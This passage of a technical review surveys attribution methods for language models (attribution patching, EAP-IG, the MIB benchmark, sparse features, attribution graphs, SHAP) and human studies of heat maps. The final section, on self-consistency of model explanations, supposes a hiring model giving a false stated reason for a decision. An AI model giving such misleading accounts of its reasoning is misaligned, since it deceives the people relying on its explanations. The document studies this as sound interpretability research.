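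Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example, the score is about 3, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. However, adding the second-order term raises the predicted drop only from 0.015 to 0.059, and the true drop is 0.498. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, the predicted drop in the example is 0.488. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version reduced the error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients (IG) would have taken about 25 days per task on a single graphics processor.

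*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes how to measure a few effects exactly, learn from them how the estimates tend to err, and correct the remaining estimates. It also warns that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that a group of high-scoring components will reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Circuits and integrated gradients

Researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. To test a circuit C, they give everything outside it the activations from the reference text and calculate

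faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is usually a difference between two logits, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full model. This test resembles keeping only the highest-ranked words of a text, but with activations from a real text in place of gaps.

Hanna and colleagues score the 32,491 connections, or edges, between components of GPT-2 Small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Their variant, EAP-IG, averages that gradient over five blends of the original and reference embeddings.

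If only one component moves in a straight line from a to a′, completeness makes its IG score equal to the effect measured by patching it. But computing that score takes more runs than patching the component once. EAP-IG reduces computation by blending the input texts, which moves all components together. Their activations then usually follow curves, but the formula still multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the endpoints, so completeness no longer guarantees that each edge's score equals its measured effect.

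The averaging in EAP-IG still helped on several of the six tasks Hanna and colleagues tried on GPT-2 Small. It raised faithfulness by about 0.1 on small circuits for choosing a later year, and by at least 0.2 for naming a capital's country. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward network too low. On indirect object identification, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while circuits based on measured effects quickly passed 0.8.

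EAP-IG's scores correlated with the measured effects at above 0.8 on every task, higher than EAP's. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all edges matched activation patching less closely than EAP's did. It matched more closely only on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four tasks and several models. It measures the faithfulness of circuits containing from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The table shows CMD for some of the combinations. IOI is indirect object identification.

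| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | IOI, Gemma 2 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
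| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| The same with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average on both measures. On CMD, where lower is better, its lead over EAP is small, with an average of 0.068 against 0.075 over all 11 combinations of model and task. EAP-IG is better on four combinations, worse on three and equal on four, and without IOI on Qwen, EAP would have the better average. Whole components do badly partly because including one also brings in all its outgoing edges.

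Measuring effects directly did not always produce the best circuits either. On Qwen, activation patching had a CMD of 0.49 for IOI, far worse than the gradient methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for activation patching because it is slow. The method also measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of changing thousands of edges together.

CMD and CPR depend mostly on large circuits, because both integrate over the share of edges and circuits with at most 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of that range. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, because smaller circuits are easier to interpret.

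Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores by training, reports first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average of 5.6, presumably for CPR. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, and so favour that answer more strongly than the full model does.

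*Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, finds that most of this lead in CPR comes from such overshooting. On the paper's own tasks, Matryoshka attribution had the best CPR for faithfulness but the worst CMD. CMD matters more for understanding how the model reaches its answer, because a circuit that outperforms the model does not reproduce its behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoder features

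A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so a correct score for it can be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, with only a few non-zero amounts fᵢ for any given text:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each direction is a feature, and fᵢ is its activation. Many features respond to something people can name, such as praise. If a feature's activation is f′ᵢ in the reference text, attribution patching estimates its effect as

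(f′ᵢ − fᵢ) × (dᵢ · ∇M)

For a feature whose activation falls from 4 to 0, with a slope of 0.3 along its direction, the estimate is −1.2.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits from such features. Its IG variant averages gradients while blending internal activations instead of input embeddings, so the compute it needs grows with the number of layers. Features whose estimated effects exceed a threshold enter the circuit. In SHIFT, an application of the method, a person inspects the features behind a classifier's decisions and switches off those that should not matter. This improved the classifier's performance on new data. In a hiring model, the features switched off might include those for an applicant's sex.

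Features are not always better units than ordinary coordinates. In another section of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for the part of a vector that stores a concept, such as the letter of the correct answer. They swapped the selected part between two runs and checked whether the output changed as expected. For Gemma 2 on easy science questions, the swap had the expected effect 70% of the time with autoencoder features and 82% with ordinary coordinates, averaged over layers.

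### Attribution graphs

Attribution scores for features are usually approximate because the functions connecting features are nonlinear. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) avoids this approximation by using transcoders, which use sparse features to reproduce a feed-forward network's output from its input. With the attention weights fixed for a given text, the connections between features are then linear.

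Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a similar approach at the AI company Anthropic to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. They replace the feed-forward networks with transcoder features and add the remaining reconstruction errors as constants. They also hold the attention weights and the denominators in layer normalisation at their values for that prompt. The score of the connection from a feature s to a later feature t is then

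A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the sum of the weights along all direct linear paths to t. This is gradient-times-input for a linear function, so the scores of all connections into t add up exactly to its input.

The activation of t is not a linear function of its input, because a feature stays off below a threshold. If two connections contribute 3 and −0.5, and the threshold is 2, the feature is on with an activation of 2.5. Removing the connection that contributes 3 leaves −0.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off and its activation falls by 2.5, not 3.

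The scores are exact for the substitute model, but that model may work differently from the original. Its output matches the original's on the prompt it was built for because the researchers add its errors back in, so the match isn't evidence that the two use the same mechanism. Without these corrections, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report that the responses generally match the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

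Fixing the attention weights also hides why the model attended to a word. In a graph of the model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention weights through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

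### SHAP scores for features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained a small separate classifier, called a readout, to predict from the features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They then calculated attribution scores for the readout's output. To measure each feature's effect, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

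One of the readouts was linear, with F(x) = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. Changing feature j from its baseline μⱼ to its actual value xⱼ then changes the output by

wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

whichever other features are present, so this is the SHAP score. The slope is wⱼ everywhere, so IG and gradient-times-input with the same baseline give the same result. With a weight of 0.5, a value of 3 and a baseline of 1, all three give a score of 1. Their agreement on a linear readout follows from algebra and is no evidence that the scores describe GPT-2.

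Their other readout was a small neural network, on which the methods can give different scores. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects across 116 features.

| Readout and score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP, IG and gradient-times-input | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear: the readout's weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network: SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
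| Neural network: IG | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network: gradient-times-input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the correlations of 0.256, 0.278, 0.279 and 0.410 were statistically significant. SHAP and IG scores therefore correlated modestly with the size of the effects but not detectably with their direction. On the neural network, the three methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them did with the effects.

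Averaging may explain why the scores missed the direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear readout, the result is the weight wⱼ times the difference between the feature's mean activation in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference, and therefore much of the score's sign, is due to chance. The weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction.

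The correlation with size could also have a simpler cause. Features with large activations tend to differ more between samples by chance, and the researchers increased those features by larger amounts. The scores also explain the readout, while the effects come from GPT-2, so a score could describe the readout perfectly and still fail this test.

Scores for individual sentences contained some information about the direction of the effect of switching a feature off. Among features active in a sentence, the scores' correlation with that direction was 0.14 for the linear readout and 0.09 for the neural network. For the averaged scores, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.44.

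Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activations had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also contribute, because a feature that a deletion switches off gets a score of −wⱼμⱼ under the linear readout. That score is small for a feature that is rarely active, however strongly the deleted word had activated it.

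## Studies of people using the scores

Most of the experiments so far did not require anyone to read the scores. Studies with people measure one of three things: whether the scores pick out the words people consider important, whether people trust the model more after seeing the scores, or whether they get better at predicting what the model will do. Only better predictions show that people learned something true about the model from the scores, because scores can match people's opinions or increase their trust without depending on the model at all.

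### Agreement with people's own judgements

Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with human judgement on two puzzles, neither of which involved a language model. In one, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, decided how much credit each symptom should get for a score of 2. In the other, 52 workers divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where the amount won depended only on the highest score. Lundberg and Lee report that people agreed much more with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, but don't say by how much.

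SHAP gives each symptom 1, and gives the men $3, $2 and $0. IG with a baseline of zero would give the first man all $5, because his result is the highest at every point on the path. Both methods divide the full $5, so the experiment is evidence about which division people find natural. Participants already knew the whole function and could not learn anything new about it from the scores.

People don't know the function a language model computes, so they can only say which words they would have used themselves. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) had three machine learning experts rank the important words in 100 film reviews and 100 tweets. They then compared these rankings with the scores for five classifiers, from the small TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge. They measured agreement by mean average precision, which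 is 1 for full agreement. The table shows some of the results for film reviews.

| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.877 | 0.698 | 0.969 |
| SHAP | 0.414 | 0.435 | 0.663 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.078 | 0.066 | 0.313 |
| Attention weights | 0.166 | 0.146 | 0.065 |

LIME's score of 0.969 doesn't show that it is faithful, because the experts' rankings contain no information about any of the five models. A program that looked up each word in a dictionary of positive and negative terms, without running a model, might score just as well. A faithful method can also score badly. On Bastings and colleagues' classifiers, it would have lost points for correctly ranking the planted token first, because no expert would have marked that token. The low scores for gradient-times-input and attention therefore don't show that those methods are unfaithful.

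Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that agreement with experts measures only plausibility. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between such agreement and faithfulness.

### Trust and reliance

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to act on a system's output. More of either is desirable only when the system is right. The paper also cites experiments in which explanations made people rely on a system more without improving their decisions. Some researchers therefore measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately from trust, as the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) shows.

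Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool. The task used photographs of birds, which the image classifier VGG-16 sorted by species. One group saw only the photographs and the model's predictions. Five groups also saw heat maps, each from a different method, including SmoothGrad and LIME, and three saw other kinds of explanation. VGG-16 has no attention weights, so despite the paper's title, the study didn't test explanations based on them.

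The "reliance" score actually measures how well participants predict whether the model is right. It adds two percentages: the share of the model's correct answers that a participant expected to be correct, and the share of its errors that the participant expected to be errors. Someone who always trusts the model gets 100% and 0%, and someone who tosses a coin gets about 50% and 50%, so both total about 100%. A heat map that only increased trust would therefore not raise the score.

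None of the five heat map groups differed significantly from the group without explanations, though Akula and Zhu don't give the figures. People did better with TCAV, which scores concepts such as stripes instead of pixels, and with explanations that describe what would have to change in the picture for the model to choose another species. This makes it less likely that the task was too hard for any explanation to help. But with about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from heat maps. A heat map that covers the bird may also look much the same whether or not the model has the right species, a problem that need not arise with text.

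Participants also rated SmoothGrad's heat maps as much less useful than TCAV, at 2.1 compared with 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 9. In a further experiment with only eight participants over several sessions, reliance improved less with heat maps than without any explanation.

### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested directly whether explanations help people predict a model. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified extracts from film reviews as positive or negative, and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. There were two tests:

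- In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and made the predictions again.
- In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, and predicted the output for an altered version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

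The model was wrong on half of the chosen examples, so participants couldn't succeed by simply giving the correct label. On text, they predicted the model's output correctly 62.7% of the time before seeing explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. The other four methods, none of which is among the five examined here, changed it by between −1.9 and 3.8 points, with similar or larger margins. These results are consistent with no benefit, but also with a gain from LIME of 10 points. On the income data, LIME's gain was 11.3 points, with a margin of 8.8. That was the only significant result among the ten combinations of method and data, so it could be due to chance.

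One of the altered reviews shows how scores can fail to help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its output after "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", which changed the output to negative. LIME had given each of the three original words a weight below 0.04, and its linear fit put the probability of "positive" at 0.91 without them. Even if that estimate was accurate for removing the words, it didn't cover the effect of replacing "human" with "devoid". After participants had seen an explanation from one of the methods, only 7 of their 13 responses were correct.

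Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on text, 4.8, although it hardly improved accuracy. A rating one point higher went with a change in accuracy of anywhere from −2.9 to 5.2 percentage points, so the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped.

### Editing text to change the output

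Predicting a classifier's output means weighing all the words in a text together, which is hard even for someone who has learned what some of them do. Arora and colleagues therefore added an editing task, for which knowing the effects of a few words is enough. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that distinguish real hotel reviews from fake ones. People do this correctly only about 60% of the time, and BERT almost 90%. Participants first guessed the classifier's answer, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident without changing what the review said about the hotel.

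Most groups saw highlighted words in 20 practice reviews, and the program updated the highlights after each edit. The 10 test reviews had no highlights. Everyone, including the control group, could see how each edit changed the classifier's confidence. The table gives the results for BERT. The last two rows use a linear model trained to imitate BERT. In the first of these, participants saw only its word weights as highlights, and in the second they also saw a list of its 20 strongest words for each class.

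| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence, practice | Fall in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 points | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 points | 6.1 points |
| IG | 56.6% | 16.5 points | 10.4 points |
| Linear imitation | 60.5% | 22.6 points | 14.9 points |
| Linear imitation and word list | 55.7% | 29.9 points | 23.6 points |

IG helped participants while they could see it. Arora and colleagues estimate its benefit during practice at 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.6), after allowing for differences between the sets of reviews. Participants shown IG also reversed the classifier's decision in 23.6% of the practice reviews, compared with 15.0% in the control group.

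This is some of the best evidence that people can learn something about a model from IG scores. IG's highlights did more than draw attention to a few words, because LIME's highlights attracted edits at least as strongly and didn't help. The fifth of the words with the strongest highlights received 49% of all word substitutions with LIME and 46% with IG. IG's highlights also helped people beyond what they could learn by trying edits and watching the classifier's confidence.

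The benefit didn't carry over to new reviews. In the test, the estimated advantage of IG was 1.0 point, with an interval from −4.6 to 6.6. This is not surprising, because an IG score describes only one word in one text. The list of words from the linear imitation describes how the classifier behaves in general, and with that list the advantage in the test was 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9). Without the list, the imitation's word weights gave an advantage of only 5.0 points, with an interval that includes zero. Understanding a model's general behavior may require a summary across many texts instead of a series of heat maps.

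Arora and colleagues also ran the experiment with a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word. Those weights are a faithful explanation, since the classifier uses them to produce its answers. People who saw them guessed the classifier's answers correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. So when people fail to predict a model from another method's scores, their failure doesn't show that the scores are unfaithful.

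The benefit of the weights was easier to detect in the editing task. They increased the fall in the linear classifier's confidence by 13.8 points during practice and by about 3 points in the test. The test increase is described as significant at the 5% level in the paper's text, but the interval in its table of estimates runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

### How people misread heat maps

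People can also misread the display, so that even accurate scores don't help them. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words in different shades of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shades were random, so the words themselves gave no clue to their importance, and a perfect reader would have gone by colour alone.

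Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. They were lower in long sentences and higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why a full stop would matter. Heat maps are supposed to prevent this error, since a model may well rely on a full stop.

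Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 English speakers and real IG scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. A word's position in its sentence had a significant effect only in the German study. Because of the length effect, an auditor looking at a hiring model's heat map could underrate "she" compared with "waitress", even if both words have the same colour.

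In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that how important a word seems to people also depends on the colours of the words next to it. They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia, coloured by random scores for 64 people and by SHAP scores for 36 people. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because people read the two words as one phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase tended to have the opposite effect. The neighbours' influence was different with SHAP scores, perhaps because the SHAP scores of nearby words are related to each other. Jacovi and colleagues claim only that such effects exist in this setting, and don't expect the details to be the same everywhere.

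When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with a bar above each word, word length no longer affected people's judgements, but people still judged a word partly by how its score ranked in the sentence. The neighbour effects are a reason to score phrases instead of words, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes methods that score pairs of words or longer passages.

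### From labels to written answers

The text classifiers in these experiments returned one label, so one heat map was enough. Explaining a language model's 100-word answer to a 200-word prompt requires a score for every pair of prompt word and answer word, or 20,000 scores, plus more for the influence of earlier answer words on later ones. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that computes such a table with IG or two other methods and has a second model describe it in words. This may spare readers the errors caused by colours and word lengths, but they depend on the second model to describe the table correctly.

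Other researchers study the model's written reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI system and said whether its reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. Asking people the same question about attribution scores would be a poor test of the scores, because the ratings in Hase and Bansal's study gave little indication of which explanations helped.

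## What a user of these scores has to argue

Suppose integrated gradients (IG) gives "she" the most negative score in a job application, and an auditor wants to claim that the hiring model would have rated the applicant higher with "he". To get from the score to the claim, the auditor has to:

1. State the target, the features that can receive a score, the baseline and the question.
2. Show that the method's formula answers that question.
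3. Show, on this model and task, that the scores predict the result of an intervention better than random scores and simple rankings do.
4. Show that the result survives changes of baseline, random seed and way of removing words.
5. Limit the claim to what the tests covered.

These steps combine proposals from several papers, which disagree about what counts as a test.

### Stating the question

Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports scores for generated text should also state an "Attribution Contract". It names the quantity to explain (such as a logit), what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and the features that can receive a score. A fixed token remains in the input at its real value while the method varies the others. Because a language model reads its own output, at least three questions are possible:

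| Question | Output | Features that can receive a score |
|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict this token? | One token | The prompt and the answer so far |
| Which part of the prompt led to this token, given the answer so far? | One token | The prompt |
| Which part of the prompt led to the answer? | The whole answer | The prompt |

When a summary contains an invented fact, asking the first question may lead to a problem in how the model continues its own text, and asking the second may lead to a passage in the source document. The contract doesn't specify which question to ask.

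A user can also hold part of the model fixed. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. The router's selection can change along IG's path, causing jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture. On 60 questions, Nguyen measured the gap between the scores' total and the actual change in output. With 200 points on the path, the median error was 47% when the router selected networks anew at each point, and 17% when it used its selections for the real text throughout.

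*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists choices that are part of the method: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity the method passes back through the network. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report these choices with every heat map, because every method relies on assumptions.

Reporting the choices makes a score reproducible, but the score may still not measure what the user's claim is about. IG with a mask baseline compares the application with a row of masks, while the auditor's claim is about the difference between the application and the same application with "he" in it. If the auditor uses the version with "he" as the baseline, the score of the one changed word equals the change in output, which the auditor could find by running the model on both versions, without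 any attribution method.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found a similar gap when language models scored the features behind their own decisions. For some models, the features with high scores were not necessarily the ones that changed the prediction when altered.

### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg trace existing tests of faithfulness to three assumptions, which they describe without necessarily endorsing them.

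Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Attention rollout fails this test on the two small networks that compute a + b, because it ranks the words in opposite orders for the two networks. But the networks use different attention weights to compute the sum, so someone interested in the mechanism could reject the assumption instead of the method.

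Under the prediction assumption, a model reasons similarly about two similar inputs if and only if it makes similar decisions about them, so scores that differ sharply between two such inputs would be unfaithful. The function min(x₁, x₂) is a counterexample. With a baseline of zero, IG gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1), although the inputs are almost the same and the output is 1 both times. The scores should differ, because a different variable limits the output in each case. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such tests are hard to apply to text, since words can't change by tiny amounts.

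Deletion tests rely on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The assumption fails for "A dull and tedious film", because removing both adjectives lowered the classifier's confidence far more than the sum of the drops from removing each one separately.

Each assumption fails for some models, so users need to say which one their test relies on and why they think it roughly holds. An auditor who removes one word at a time could also remove some pairs of words, to check whether the effect of removing both is the sum of their separate effects.

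Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to grade faithfulness by degree rather than judge a method either faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it must be wrong about some inputs, and one such input is little evidence about its value elsewhere. A method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. They leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness and how much is enough.

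### A prediction that could turn out wrong

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers trusted heat maps because they looked convincing, often without comparing them with a suitable baseline. They want researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

Their example concerns neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak. A better hypothesis is that removing them lowers accuracy. The best is that removing them lowers accuracy on images with curves in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and it includes a comparison with the effect of removing a pattern spread over many neurons.

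The auditor can strengthen the claim about "she" in the same way. "The model cares about pronouns" is vague, and "the pronoun has a non-zero score" would be true of almost any word. "Replacing 'she' with 'he' raises the rating" can be tested. A stronger hypothesis is that, over several hundred applications, the replacement changes the rating more when the pronoun's score is larger. The auditor should also test the rival hypothesis that the model relies on first names, by replacing those and comparing the effects. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) requires predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure, so the auditor should decide in advance how strong a relationship would support the claim.

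Beating chance may be too easy a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper reports that, similarly, a simple classifier trained on the activations of BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and comparing the results. The auditor should also compare word scores with rankings that need no attribution method, such as the words' position or rarity.

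Nguyen's experiments provide some of the evidence a user needs. On the mixture-of-experts model, IG's ranking did better than random rankings for 91% of the tokens tested when he removed the top-ranked features first, and for 78% when he revealed them first. He didn't compare IG's ranking with simple rankings. The size of the error in the scores' total correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). A user therefore needs separate evidence that the scores satisfy an axiom and that they predict the effects of interventions.

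The intervention also has to match the question. Nguyen's rule is to alter only the features that can receive a score, leave everything else fixed, and measure the probability of the original answer instead of letting the model write a new one, which would test something else.

### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by the developers of the diffusion model Steerling-8B at Guide Labs, calls the two conditions in its definition of faithfulness agreement and validity. Let Δ be the measured change in a logit after an intervention, and Δ̂ the change predicted from the scores alone. Agreement requires

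|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every intervention in a stated family, where ξ is the tolerance. Validity requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs.

Agreement is informative only if the family of interventions includes some that the user did not already run to compute the scores. Suppose the scores for "dull" and "tedious" are the falls in confidence when a mask replaces each word alone, 0.02 each. They agree perfectly with single-word masking because they are the measured effects. The scores add up to a predicted fall of 0.04 when both words are masked. If the actual fall is 0.45, they fail at any tolerance below 0.41. Guide Labs also defines its word scores by masking one word at a time, but uses logits instead of probabilities.

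Validity is a sensible response to the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but most decoders never learned to handle masked text. A strict reading of the condition would exclude even the 91% result above. Replacing "she" with "he" often avoids this problem, because the edited text is still an ordinary application. Someone auditing an existing chatbot can therefore meet the condition with realistic replacements, without retraining the model.

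### Where the authors disagree

Leavitt and Morcos want experiments with people, mainly to learn whether explanations help them predict the network's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg say that users' performance is unrelated to faithfulness, but they object to measuring how well people do their own work with an explanation. They list predicting the model's output among the existing tests, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Still, people can fail to predict a model from faithful scores, as they did with Arora and colleagues' linear classifier.

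They also differ on whether scores should depend on how a model computes its output. Leavitt and Morcos accept implementation invariance as a requirement. Guide Labs counts a model as inherently interpretable only if the scored variables are part of its computation, and stresses that equally accurate models can work differently inside.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This fairly describes the dispute between IG and SHAP over min(x₁, x₂). Their argument is less convincing once the user has named an intervention, because an experiment can then test which scores better predict the intervention's effect.

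### When less is enough

An engineer who wants to know why a model misroutes refund requests can compute gradient-times-input, pick the ten highest-scoring words and edit each one. If three of the edits fix the problem, the scores have saved her from trying every word, and if none does, she has lost little time. She doesn't need general evidence that the scores are faithful, because she bases her conclusion on the edits.

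Leavitt and Morcos accept using an interpretability method to suggest a hypothesis that other methods then test, and they call intuition "an indispensable first step". Kramár and colleagues likewise use attribution patching to shortlist components, then patch each one.

The words left off a shortlist may still matter. The engineer also needs to confirm any pattern on new messages. If she looks through hundreds of heat maps and keeps the most striking, she will probably see a pattern even if the scores are noise.

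### A worked case: scoring a model's stated reasons

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution scores to judge whether a model's explanations match its decisions, which requires more than a shortlist. Two Llama 3 models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations of each answer. The researchers scored the prompt's tokens once for the answer and once for each explanation, then calculated the rank correlation between the answer's scores and each explanation's scores. They call a high correlation self-consistency.

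The idea comes from CC-SHAP, a measure that Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). CC-SHAP takes over four minutes per example, so Admoni and colleagues used LIME and a form of IG instead. They then trained the models to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. On one set of commonsense questions, this raised the larger model's average LIME correlation from 0.182 to 0.206, with almost no change in accuracy.

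The paper states most of its question well. The target is the log-probability of the whole answer or explanation. LIME uses padding tokens as its baseline and 500 altered prompts, and integrated gradients uses 25 points. But the paper's account of the features is inconsistent. The main text gives punctuation as an example of what the researchers excluded, while an appendix says they kept it.

The scores show which prompt words made the explanation more or less likely, but not whether the explanation is true. Suppose a hiring model ignores "she" and truthfully writes, "I did not consider that the applicant is a woman." The word "she" strongly influences that sentence but not the decision, which lowers the correlation between the explanation's scores and the decision's scores. If the model did use "she" and writes, "I rejected her because she lacks experience", the word influences both, which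 raises the correlation even though the explanation is false. Admoni and colleagues have to assume that such cases are rare.

The paper reports no test of whether the scores predict the effect of an intervention, such as whether removing high-scoring words changes the answer or explanation more than removing random words. It also doesn't report how strongly the scores for two unrelated outputs would correlate. Some prompt tokens may score highly whatever the model writes, which would produce a positive correlation even if the answer and explanation had no shared reasons. Scoring an unrelated continuation of the same prompt would provide a control.

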